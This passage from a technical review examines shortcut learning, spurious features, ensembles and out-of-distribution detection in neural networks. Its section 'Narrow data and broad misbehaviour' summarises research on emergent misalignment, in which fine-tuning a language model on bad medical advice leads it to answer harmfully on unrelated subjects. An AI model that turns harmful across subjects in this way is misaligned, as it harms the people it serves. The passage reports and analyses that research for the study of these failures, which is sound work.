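Retraining one layer roughly matched Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually helps. The gain on CelebA is also partly due to a weak baseline, since Puli and colleagues reached 72.8% worst-group accuracy on it with the ordinary log-loss after tuning the learning rate and weight decay.

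The method needs someone to identify the misleading feature and label it in the balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all rival methods use such labels too, at least to choose their settings, and that a developer who has the labels should train on them. They mention later work by Qiu and colleagues that avoids these labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

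Training the last layer on held-out examples worked considerably better than reusing the training data, probably because the network had memorised the exceptions in the training data, so they no longer showed how it would classify new ones.

Some failures originate in layers before the last one. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a standard ResNet-50 classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Last-layer retraining also helped little with drawings and other renditions of familiar objects, where the background is not the main difficulty.

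The title of the original paper claims that retraining the last layer is sufficient. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested this claim on realistic medical data. They found that the method can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This would be expected if the representation mixes the reliable feature with the shortcut, since a new last layer can only reweight what it receives.

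### Why averaging more networks may not help

An ordinary ensemble trains copies of a network from different random starts and averages their predictions. One copy might use a feature that another ignores, but averaging removes only the differences between the copies and keeps any preference they share.

The linear example shows both effects. Suppose one copy starts from the weights (1, −2) and another from (−1, 2). Gradient descent never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to (3, 1), so the copies treat the second feature differently for a very long time. But their perpendicular parts are equal and opposite, and averaging the logits cancels them. The ensemble's weights are therefore a multiple of (3, 1), and the first feature supplies 90% of its margin.

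Shah and colleagues tested ensembles of independently trained networks as one of several remedies. The networks tended to learn the same simple feature, so combining them did not add the complex features.

Variation between copies does not guarantee a good ensemble either. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues varied widely on sentences that swap subject and object, but averaged only 19% accuracy. A majority vote can be right on a sentence only if at least half of the models are right. With that average, this can happen on at most 38% of the sentences, so the vote would do worse than guessing.

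### Training rules to disagree

To find the ignored feature, one can train several classifiers that all fit the labelled data and reward them for making different predictions on other inputs. Those inputs need no labels, but they must include cases where the features point to different labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues built a method called D-BAT on this idea. It trains one classifier normally, then trains another on the same examples with an extra term for each unlabelled input:

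−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the old and new classifiers give to the label +1, and the expression in square brackets is the probability that labels drawn from the two would differ. The term is 3.92 when both probabilities are 0.01, and it falls to 0.02 if p₂ rises to 0.99.

In the running example, the first classifier outputs −1 on the unlabelled input (−3, 1), so the second must output +1. It must also keep 3w₁ + w₂ above zero to fit the training data. Together, these conditions require w₂ > 3|w₁|, so the second classifier must rely mainly on the feature the first neglected.

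*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes a related method, DivDis, which trains several last layers on top of one shared network. It penalises the mutual information between each pair of layers' answers on unlabelled data from the setting where the classifier will be used, rather than requiring opposite answers. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about another. With two equally common labels, it is ln 2 (about 0.69) if two layers always agree or always disagree, and zero if their answers are independent, in which case they agree half the time.

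The difference matters when the unlabelled data include inputs on which the features agree as well as inputs on which they conflict. If all four combinations of two features are equally common, the predictions of a rule based on the first feature and a rule based on the second have no mutual information, although they agree on half of the inputs. Training the rules to disagree on every input would push at least one of them away from the correct answer on that half.

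The unlabelled inputs show where the rules differ but not which rule is right, so DivDis uses a few labels from the new setting to select the rule that predicts them best. If two rules disagree about (−3, 1), one correct label for that input is enough to choose between them. Choosing among eight rules takes three labels if each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, and more if the labels eliminate fewer. *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports substantially better performance than earlier methods on data that leave the choice of rule very open, and describes the amount of unlabelled data and labels needed as modest.

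Disagreement can also come from a useless feature. For example, the inputs might have a third coordinate that is zero in all the training data and one in the unlabelled data. The weights (0.3, 0.1, 10) would fit the training examples exactly as well as before, but give the answer +1 on (−3, 1, 1). They meet the disagreement requirement without relying any more on the second feature. If all the candidates are like this, using a few labels to choose among them can only find the least bad one.

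Tiwari and Shenoy's feature sieve works inside a single network and needs no second data set. A small auxiliary network predicts the label from an early layer. Training alternates between improving the auxiliary network and changing the early layers to make the auxiliary network's predictions uninformative, while the main network continues to learn the task. Features that predict the label too easily therefore tend to disappear from the early layers, and the main network has to use other features. The sieve can suppress perfectly reliable features as well as shortcuts if they are easy to learn, so a developer still has to check whether removing them helped.

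### Several adaptations at once

Shamsi and colleagues applied diversity to networks that adapt to new images after training. They had found that runs with almost the same final prediction entropy differed by 12 points in accuracy. Their method keeps three copies of the network's normalisation weights, which rescale its internal signals, and leaves all the other weights fixed and shared. Each copy adapts to the incoming images by lowering the entropy of its predictions, and an added term favours differences between the copies.

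They tried several such terms. One rewards a large Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the copies' predictions, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Another compares how the copies' losses respond to small changes in the image, and is meant to discourage copies from responding to the same changes. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would encourage this instead, but the text around it describes a penalty.)

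The tests used severely distorted ImageNet photographs that arrived one at a time. With a vision transformer, the best existing method averaged 60.6%. Three copies reached 62.2% without a diversity term, and 63.4% and 63.1% with the two terms just described. More than half of the improvement therefore came from ordinary averaging.

Diversity mattered more when the images given to a ResNet-50 were spread very unevenly across classes. Plain averaging raised accuracy only from 41.65% to 41.74%, while the term based on changes to the image raised it to 43.3%. However, adaptation lowered accuracy on foggy images, from 33.6% without adapting to 1.0% with the existing single-copy method and 15.8% with three diverse copies.

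Unlike DivDis, this method never uses labels to choose one copy. It combines the predictions of all three, which takes about three times as much computation as a single copy. Combining them helps if their errors differ, but it cannot show which copy relies on the right feature. Accuracy on distorted photographs is only indirect evidence about which features the copies use.

### Shortcuts in written-out reasoning

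Language models can fail in the same way when they learn to solve problems step by step. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions modulo 10, which means keeping only the last digit of each result. In add(square(double(2)), 1), for example, doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

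Two six-layer models learned from the same expressions, with the same calculations presented in different ways. In chain-of-thought training, the model reads everything written so far, including all the other subproblems. In recursive training, each subproblem starts in a new context, and only its answer returns to the calculation that needed it.

With enough data, both were almost perfect on new expressions like those in training. The researchers then trained models only on calculations whose records were under 595 tokens (the units of text a model reads) and tested them on calculations with longer records.

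| Length of record, relative to the training limit | Recursive | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At twice the training length, the chain-of-thought model did little better than picking one of the ten digits at random. The recursive model's accuracy fell only on the longest records, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

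Yang and colleagues could not tell from these failures what the chain-of-thought model had learned, so they planted known shortcuts. In one version, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. In another, the answer depended on whether its position in the record was odd or even. The model scored at least 99.7% on each of the six versions while the shortcut held. When the shortcut no longer held, accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%. Between 69.7% and 99.3% of the model's answers were the ones the shortcut indicated, so it was consistently applying the wrong rule rather than failing at random.

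The recursive model's accuracy stayed at or above 86% because the model never had access to the shortcut. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a model has access to misleading context, but not that recursive training makes a model rely on better cues among those available to it.

### Why a shorter rule wins

Yang and colleagues explain the result through description length, as Marty and colleagues did, but for the case in which every candidate rule fits the training data perfectly. An idealised learner then chooses the rule with the shortest description. If that rule takes b bits and the n training examples are independent, its error on new examples of the same kind is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

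(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

This guarantee applies to shortcuts as well as to the intended rule, and it can be stronger for a shortcut. For 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, it limits the error of a 200-bit shortcut to 1.4% and that of a 2,000-bit intended rule to 13.9%. Neither limit applies to inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training examples.

Suppose a learner must accept strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones, and it trains on every binary string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing these two may take fewer bits than describing how to count. If so, a learner that picks the shortest rule fitting the data would reject every longer string, including valid ones such as 000111.

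Yang and colleagues also prove that shortcuts of this kind must fail on at least one subproblem from the training data when it is shown alone, even though they answer it correctly in its original context. Suppose a rule fits the training data by reading the whole record, and is shorter than any rule that fits the data by reading only the current subproblem. If it gave the same answers when shown only the subproblem, it would also fit the data that way, which contradicts the assumption that it is shorter than every rule that does so.

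The theorem covers any rule that fits the training data and is shorter than every rule of the restricted kind, but it does not show that gradient descent finds such a rule. The experiments with planted shortcuts are better evidence about trained transformers, though they used small models and artificial expressions rather than large models adapted to everyday language.

### Narrow data and broad misbehaviour

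Fine-tuning a large language model poses a similar choice between rules. Suppose a developer trains a helpful model on examples of bad medical advice. The model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers in general. Both rules fit the examples, because all the examples are about medicine.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, describes how fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model misbehave across many unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before the finding was published did not expect it. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes. It occurs even when training can change a layer's table of weights only by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers.

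Soligo, Turner and colleagues later obtained both solutions on the same kind of data and found that training favoured the general one. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution, and they obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's answers and the original model's answers on other subjects. The general solution achieved a lower training loss for a given size of change to the weights, and random changes to the weights raised its loss less than the narrow solution's. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model drifted towards the general solution.

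The linear example suggests how such a preference could arise. Suppose the first coordinate represents a tendency to answer harmfully on any subject, and the second a tendency to answer harmfully on medical questions. Every training example is (3, 1), and a question about another subject is (3, 0). With the max-margin weights (0.3, 0.1), the question about another subject has 90% of the training margin. The general tendency alone would need a weight of 1/3 to reach a margin of 1, while the narrow one alone would need a weight of 1. If the sizes were reversed, so that training examples were (1, 3) and other questions (1, 0), only 10% of the margin would carry over. These sizes are invented, and in a real model they would depend on what pretraining had made easy to change.

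A change made by fine-tuning on one subject seems to carry over to others partly because the pretrained model already represents them in related ways. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the activity on training and test questions in fairly similar directions.

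Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule when fine-tuning on one narrow data set, to look for other minima of the loss. None of the strong runs behaved better on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the comparison of the two solutions, in which the narrow one needed a special penalty. The BERT experiments differed, because runs with similar scores could behave very differently on misleading sentences. But Zhang and colleagues searched over schedules for only one data set, and they could have missed a minimum where the model behaves better.

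The size and persistence of the effect are less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but the researchers traced most of this recovery to differences in response length in their training sets. Once they had evened out the lengths, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports earlier findings that misalignment scores change substantially when a different judge rates the same answers, and that these scores do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful data set with a matching harmless one.

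Language models share the basic problem with classifiers, since the training data do not determine behaviour on other subjects and training still tends to favour one outcome. The comparison is much weaker as an explanation of why training favours that outcome. In Waterbirds, researchers can change the background without changing the bird, but no one can yet change a language model's "general harmfulness" while keeping everything else in its answer the same. There is also no agreed way to measure, before training, whether the general rule is simpler than the narrow one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the reason for the broad effect as contested. The general solution's lower loss and greater stability are evidence that training favours it, but they do not show that gradient starvation or the pull towards a large margin is the cause.

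## Why a classifier may fail to notice that an input is unusual

A wrong answer on an unusual input does less harm if a detector flags the input first. Most detectors use the classifier's output or internal representation rather than the input itself, on the assumption that an unusual input will produce unusual values there. But a network trained only to predict labels may not respond to everything that makes an input unusual.

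### Two Gaussian features and the input (1, 1000)

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, illustrate the problem with two features, x₁ and x₂. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so about 95% of their values lie between −2 and 2. The label is the sign of x₁, except that noise occasionally flips it. After training, the classifier receives the input (1, 1000). Its first feature is ordinary, and its second is a thousand standard deviations from the mean.

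The rule sign(x₁) minimises the population risk under the 0-1 loss, although the paper calls it the best rule in terms of the empirical risk. A flexible model can reach a lower empirical risk by memorising the flipped labels. If noise flips 1% of the labels, the sign rule misclassifies about 100 of 10,000 training examples. A rule that makes an exception at each of those points misclassifies none, although the exceptions don't help on new examples.

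The second feature, x₂, is irrelevant to the label, so a classifier that ignores it doesn't lose a way to predict the label. This differs from x = y(3, 1), where the second feature predicts the label perfectly but is redundant because the first does too. If 1% of the labels are flipped, the classifier that minimises the population log-loss gives the label +1 a probability of 99% whenever x₁ is positive, including on (1, 1000).

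Whether this input should be flagged as unusual depends on what x₂ measures. van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that an extreme value matters if the features are medical measurements, but not if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data could be identical in both cases.

### An alarm that costs nothing

A rule could answer sign(x₁) but raise an alarm when |x₂| > 10. If x₂ is standard normal, the probability of an alarm is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ per example. Even with a trillion training examples, the chance that the alarm ever goes off is about one in 66 billion. The rule therefore fits any realistic sample exactly as well as the same rule without an alarm. If the alarm sets the logit to 0, it raises the population log-loss by only about 10⁻²³.

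The loss is therefore compatible with an alarm but provides no training signal for learning one. An alarm with a threshold of 20 would fit the data equally well, and so would one that responds only to values below −10 and therefore misses (1, 1000).

van Amersfoort and colleagues find it natural to prefer the decisions of a generative model, which estimates how probable each input is. A Gaussian fitted to these data would give (1, 1000) an extremely low density. But Li and colleagues show that a better model of familiar inputs can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with variance 1. Suppose the model is a normal distribution with mean μ and the detector flags inputs with a low density. The correct model, μ = 0, has an AUROC of 0.86. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the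 model fits the data worse and worse, but the AUROC rises to 0.92, because the detector then ranks inputs simply by how large they are. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the same detector would have an AUROC of 0.08. The best detector depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and the training data don't contain that information.

### From the loss to a missed alarm

The argument that ordinary training can make a detector miss unusual inputs has three premises:

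- The loss does not reward a network for representing irrelevant features.
- Training may therefore produce a representation that omits them.
- A detector that reads only the representation cannot respond to what it omits.

van Amersfoort and colleagues call the result feature collapse, meaning that the network maps distinct inputs, including unfamiliar ones, to the same region of its representation. A network avoids collapse if it has enough sensitivity, so that its representation changes when the input does. Collapse can be good for accuracy, since a classifier benefits from treating varied pictures of a cat alike.

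The claim about the loss is correct for the population risk but needs a qualification for finite samples. A network that memorises the flipped labels can use x₂ to tell the flipped examples from their neighbours, so training can reward some dependence on x₂. This applies only at values that occur in the data, and nothing ensures a useful response at x₂ = 1,000.

The log-loss alone does not determine whether training removes the feature x₂ from the network. It pushes the output's dependence on x₂ towards zero, because any such dependence makes predictions worse on average. But an inner layer can keep x₂ while the last layer ignores it, without increasing the log-loss. A penalty on large weights would favour removing x₂ from the inner layer too, so removal is possible and sometimes likely.

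If (1, 0) and (1, 1000) have the same representation, any detector that uses only that representation must give them the same score. But this causes the detector to miss an unusual input only if the features that the network uses also have ordinary values. Most unfamiliar images differ from the training images in many ways, and some of the differences affect those features.

This is why ordinary networks detect many unfamiliar images, though they still miss many others. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a plain softmax network on the CIFAR-10 photographs and used its confidence to separate them from pictures of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.906. A smaller network trained on pictures of clothing separated them from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.843.

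### Blindness and overconfidence

A detector can also fail when the network does respond to the unusual feature. On the data set x = y(3, 1), the linear rules with weights (1/3, 0) and (0.3, 0.1) both give every training example a margin of 1. Of the rules that achieve this margin, the first has the smallest sum of absolute weights and the second has the smallest Euclidean norm. The table shows how each responds to the input (1, 1000).

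| Rule | Logit on (1, 1) | Logit on (1, 1000) | Confidence on (1, 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 0) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 58% |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.4 | 100.3 | Almost exactly 100% |

The rule (1/3, 0) ignores the second feature. A detector that flags low confidence would flag (1, 1000), but only because x₁ is 1 instead of 3, which puts the confidence below the 73% of training examples. The same detector would not flag (3, 1000), and no other function of the logit could do better, because this input has the same logit as a training example with x₁ = 3.

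The rule (0.3, 0.1) is overconfident. Its logit on (1, 1000) is a hundred times larger than on any training example, which is evidence that something is wrong. A detector that flags low confidence ranks this input as more familiar than the training data, but one that flags unusually large logits would catch it. Using the output differently can therefore sometimes fix overconfidence, but fixing blindness requires a different representation or another source of information.

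### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that overconfidence of this kind is almost unavoidable in ReLU networks. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, within each. If one multiplies an input x by a growing number α, the product αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

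α(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are that region's weights and constant for the class. If vₖ · x is 0.2 for one class and 0.1 for the other, and the constants are equal, the logits differ by 0.1α. At α = 100, the difference is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. The theorem says that the confidence tends to 100% for almost every x, provided that no region has identical weights for two classes. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make networks less confident, only delays this.

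The theorem is about scaling the whole input, whereas (1, 1000) has only one extreme feature. Under the rule (1/3, 0), the confidence stays at 58% however much x₂ alone increases. The theorem also doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, so Hein and colleagues ran experiments as well. They multiplied images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they brought the pixel values back into the permitted range, 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%.

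The architecture causes the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink exponentially with the squared distance from a training example. Far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero, so the network gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K.

Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to have low confidence on noise, including the most misleading noise they could find near each noise image. For CIFAR-10, average confidence on this misleading noise fell from 100% to 11.2%. The AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981, but against CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of other kinds of object, it hardly changed (from 0.856 to 0.852). This training helped with some real images, but not with those most similar to the training data.

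### Reversion to a constant prediction

Many unfamiliar inputs, however, make a classifier less confident. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For the log-loss, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. They observed this pattern in eight data sets of images and text, with three losses, and in both convolutional networks and transformers.

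Kang and colleagues explain a network's response to unusual inputs by the size of its internal signals. They found that the weights of a trained layer respond strongly to only a few directions, and that the representations of training inputs lie mostly along them. The representations of noisy or rotated images lie less along these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In their networks, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

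A theorem for a simplified network links this to training's tendency toward large margins. In sufficiently deep and wide ReLU networks, the layers of large-margin solutions respond almost exclusively to one direction. If the representation at any layer has little component along that direction, the output is small.

The findings of Hein and colleagues concern inputs that grow without limit, while the experiments on reversion use images within the normal range of pixel values. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and say they cannot yet predict when reversion will occur.

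If their explanation is correct, ignoring many features can even help detection. An image that contains none of the features the network uses provides little evidence for any class, so confidence falls. The input (1, 1000) is harder to detect because x₁ still provides its usual evidence. The hardest inputs for this kind of detector would then be those that combine a familiar cue with something strange that the network ignores.

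A classifier that reverts to the best constant prediction can still be confident. If 99% of the training scans are healthy, that prediction is 99% "healthy", and the classifier might give the same prediction for a scan from a broken machine.

Changing what the network predicts can make its constant output more cautious. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became stranger. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in their training.

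### Excessive invariance

A classifier can ignore even features that determine the class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this with an invertible network, whose final representation contains as many numbers as the image and can be used to reconstruct it exactly. The first 1,000 numbers were the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classifier ignored the rest.

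The researchers combined the logits of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first, and therefore the same probability for each of the 1,000 classes. They could pair almost any visible content with any set of logits this way. A similar attack on ResNet-152, an ordinary image network, also worked, though it matched the logits only approximately.

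Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance, where the network's output stays the same even though the input's true class has changed. The same network can also be excessively sensitive, as in the better-known adversarial examples, where a tiny change to the input changes the output but not the true class.

They give the log-loss as a major reason. It rewards logits that contain information about the label, but they need not contain every feature that carries this information. The neglected features in this case are redundant, unlike x₂ in the Gaussian example.

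The experiment also shows that a classifier can perform well without discarding any information about its input. The invertible network's full representation determined every pixel, yet its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A detector that used only the logits would have missed the constructed images, but the information needed to tell them apart was in the representation's unused numbers.

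Jacobsen and colleagues proposed training a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, while training the main network to prevent this. This training moves information about the label into the logits. It would not help with the input (1, 1000), because x₂ contains no information about the label and could stay among the unused numbers.

Making a network less sensitive can also make this problem worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) report that classifiers trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction. All these images were constructed to fool the network, so the results show that such failures exist but not how often they occur with ordinary unfamiliar images.

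### When all the training images share a domain

Networks for specialised tasks are often trained on only one kind of image, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Everything that distinguishes a slide from a holiday photograph is useless for classifying the slides. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that supervised training on such data inevitably discards this information.

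Their theorem assumes that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where z is the representation, β is a constant and I is mutual information. The first term charges for every bit that z retains about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. If the domain features are independent of the features that determine the class, retaining a bit about them costs one bit and earns nothing. The best representation that still predicts the label therefore contains no information about them.

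Ordinary log-loss does not penalize a network for retaining information, so training does not inevitably discard what classification doesn't need. The invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues retained all the information in its inputs and still classified well. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice.

A representation can also carry little or no information about a feature on the training distribution and still reveal that feature on other inputs. In the Gaussian example, the representation could contain the sign of x₁ and a second number, which is 1 if |x₂| > 10 and 0 otherwise. On training inputs, the second number carries only about 10⁻²¹ bits of information about x₂, yet it is enough to detect that (1, 1000) is unusual. Exactly minimising the formula would remove this number, but no real training procedure could respond to such a small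 improvement.

The experiments are more informative than the theorem. The researchers used 11 specialised data sets and withheld a third of the classes in each, so they could test detectors on new classes from the same domain as well as on images from other domains. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepted. A detector that couldn't distinguish the two would accept 95% of unfamiliar images as well.

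The table gives averages over ten of the data sets for DINOv2, a network pretrained on a wide variety of images. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's representation is from those of similar training images. The Mahalanobis detector measures the representation's distance from the class averages, allowing for the spread of the training data.

| Network | Detector | New classes accepted | Other domains accepted |
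|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the task | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the task | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the task | Softmax confidence | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours in both | 65.2% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning made the nearest-neighbour detector much worse at rejecting images from other domains and better at rejecting new classes, which is good evidence that supervised training can weaken a representation's response to features that don't help with the labels. But the loss was far from complete. On the same fine-tuned network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted less than half as many images from other domains as softmax confidence did. Much of softmax confidence's failure therefore came from how that score is computed from the network.

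Performance also varied greatly between collections. For a fine-tuned ResNet-50 that classified colon tissue, the softmax detector accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays, 38.2% of handwritten digits and 96.1% of photographs of textures. (The paper's abstract gives 53% for the digits, but this is the average over all the foreign collections.)

The last row of the table shows the remedy that Yang, Kar and colleagues propose. A pretrained network first filters out images from other domains, and then a detector on the fine-tuned network looks for new classes. The filter works less well when the training images are very varied. For a collection of rock photographs that included a marble countertop, the filter had to allow such large distances that the combined detector still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains.

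The researchers used the detectors' performance to infer how much information the representations contained, but did not measure it. They accept that a detector can perform poorly even when the information is present.

### What a detector can find in supervised features

Li and colleagues tried to distinguish information that a representation lacks from information that a detector fails to use. They argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes performs a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its confidence indicates which known label fits best, and its features capture what helps to choose among those labels.

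In one small experiment, a Mahalanobis detector had to recognise dogs as new using a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The detector's AUROC was 0.537, hardly better than chance. Dogs largely share the features that separate cats from airplanes, so the training task did little to make the network represent what distinguishes dogs from cats.

For networks trained on all of ImageNet, they also trained a linear classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. It could not perfectly separate the two on the more difficult collections, and they describe the remaining error as irreducible for any method based on the features. That claim is too strong, because they tested only a linear classifier, and a nonlinear one can sometimes recover more information, as in the earlier example of 3x₁ + x₂, where both features could only be +1 or −1.

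Much of the remaining failure came from the detector making poor use of information in the representation. The Mahalanobis detector combines many directions in the representation, most of which are useless for recognising a particular kind of unfamiliar image. When Li and colleagues chose how many directions to keep by looking at the unfamiliar images, the detector's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect cannot choose the directions in advance.

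A classifier's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether an input is familiar. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on the logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. They also tended to flag familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label fitted, and uncertainty about which label is right does not mean that none is.

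Li and colleagues report similar failures in a language model trained on MultiNLI, whose detectors accepted more than 95% of SNLI examples as familiar. That evidence is harder to interpret because SNLI uses the same three-way classification task with different sentences, so accepting its examples is not necessarily a mistake.

Measuring disagreement between plausible classifiers does not solve the problem either. Suppose the data leave the weight on x₂ uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The classifiers then disagree widely on (1, 1000), because their logits have a standard deviation of about 50. With a million times as many examples, the uncertainty about the weight shrinks by a factor of about 1,000, and the standard deviation of the logits falls to 0.05. The classifiers now agree, although the input is as unusual as before. Li and colleagues make this argument in general terms,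 and in an experiment with three ImageNet classes they found that detection got worse as the amount of familiar data increased.

### Detectors trained without labels

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) warn in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that training a detector without labels can also cause it to neglect features. A network trained on another task, such as recognising how far an image is rotated, may instead ignore the features that define the classes. Their theorem also assumes that training compresses the representation as far as possible, and concludes that the representation contains no information about a label that is independent of the training task.

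To test for this, they withheld a quarter of the classes from collections of facial expressions, cars and food. Familiar and unfamiliar images then looked much alike, and the same face could appear in both with different expressions. An ordinary supervised classifier's confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.71 on faces, 0.69 on cars and 0.79 on food. The detectors trained without labels scored 0.46–0.55 on faces, 0.51–0.54 on cars and 0.50–0.64 on food.

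CLIPN, a detector built on a model pretrained on images and captions, did much better on cars and food, reaching 0.81 and 0.85 with its best scoring method. The same method reached only 0.44 on faces. Yang, Yu and Desell explain that the pretraining captions often named cars by make and model, whereas "angry" could describe a picture of a fist.

The pretrained DINOv2 network had the same weakness, rejecting almost all foreign domains but accepting 79.7% of new classes. A detector needs features that change with the kind of novelty it has to find, and neither supervised nor unsupervised training guarantees that a network will learn all of them.

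### Why better classifiers often detect more

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that a network's accuracy on familiar classes was highly correlated with its ability to recognise that an image belonged to none of them. If learning to classify simply meant learning to ignore features, more accurate classifiers should be worse at this. The correlation held across different losses and architectures, and in a large test on ImageNet. By improving a classifier's accuracy, they also raised a simple detector based on its largest logit to the best published results on several benchmarks.

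A plausible reason is that accurate classification requires more features. A network that only separates cats from airplanes can ignore almost everything about a dog, but one that separates many breeds of cat has to represent fur, ears and faces in detail. Some of these features will also respond to a dog.

Later results on larger networks partly support this. Li and colleagues found that detection improved with larger networks and more varied pretraining data, but only slowly on the hardest comparison. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, their linear classifier had an error of more than 5%. They did not directly test the correlation with accuracy.

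The fine-tuning results suggest that the correlation between task accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs does not extend to images from other domains. Training DINOv2 on a specialised task presumably made it more accurate on that task, and it improved the detection of new classes from the same domain, as one would expect from Vaze and colleagues' results. But the same training also raised the percentage of images from other domains that the nearest-neighbour detector accepted, from 0.9% to 25.4%. A developer who picked the network with the higher task accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at rejecting such images.

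## Methods that keep a network sensitive to changes in its input

The log-loss does not reward a network for responding to input changes that don't change the label. A developer who wants unusual inputs to have unusual representations has to add that requirement, for example by penalising insensitivity during training or by restricting the functions each layer can compute.

### Distances to class centroids

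van Amersfoort and colleagues took the first approach in a method they call deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). DUQ replaces the softmax with a measure of distance. Each class c has a centroid e_c, which is a list of n numbers, and a matrix W_c that picks out the features relevant to that class. For an input with the representation f(x), the network computes

K_c = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

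where σ sets how quickly the value falls with distance. At the centroid, K_c is 1. With σ = 0.1, the setting for their image experiments, it falls to 0.61 when the coordinates typically differ from the centroid's by 0.1, and to 0.01 when they differ by 0.3. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c. If even the largest value is small, the input counts as unfamiliar.

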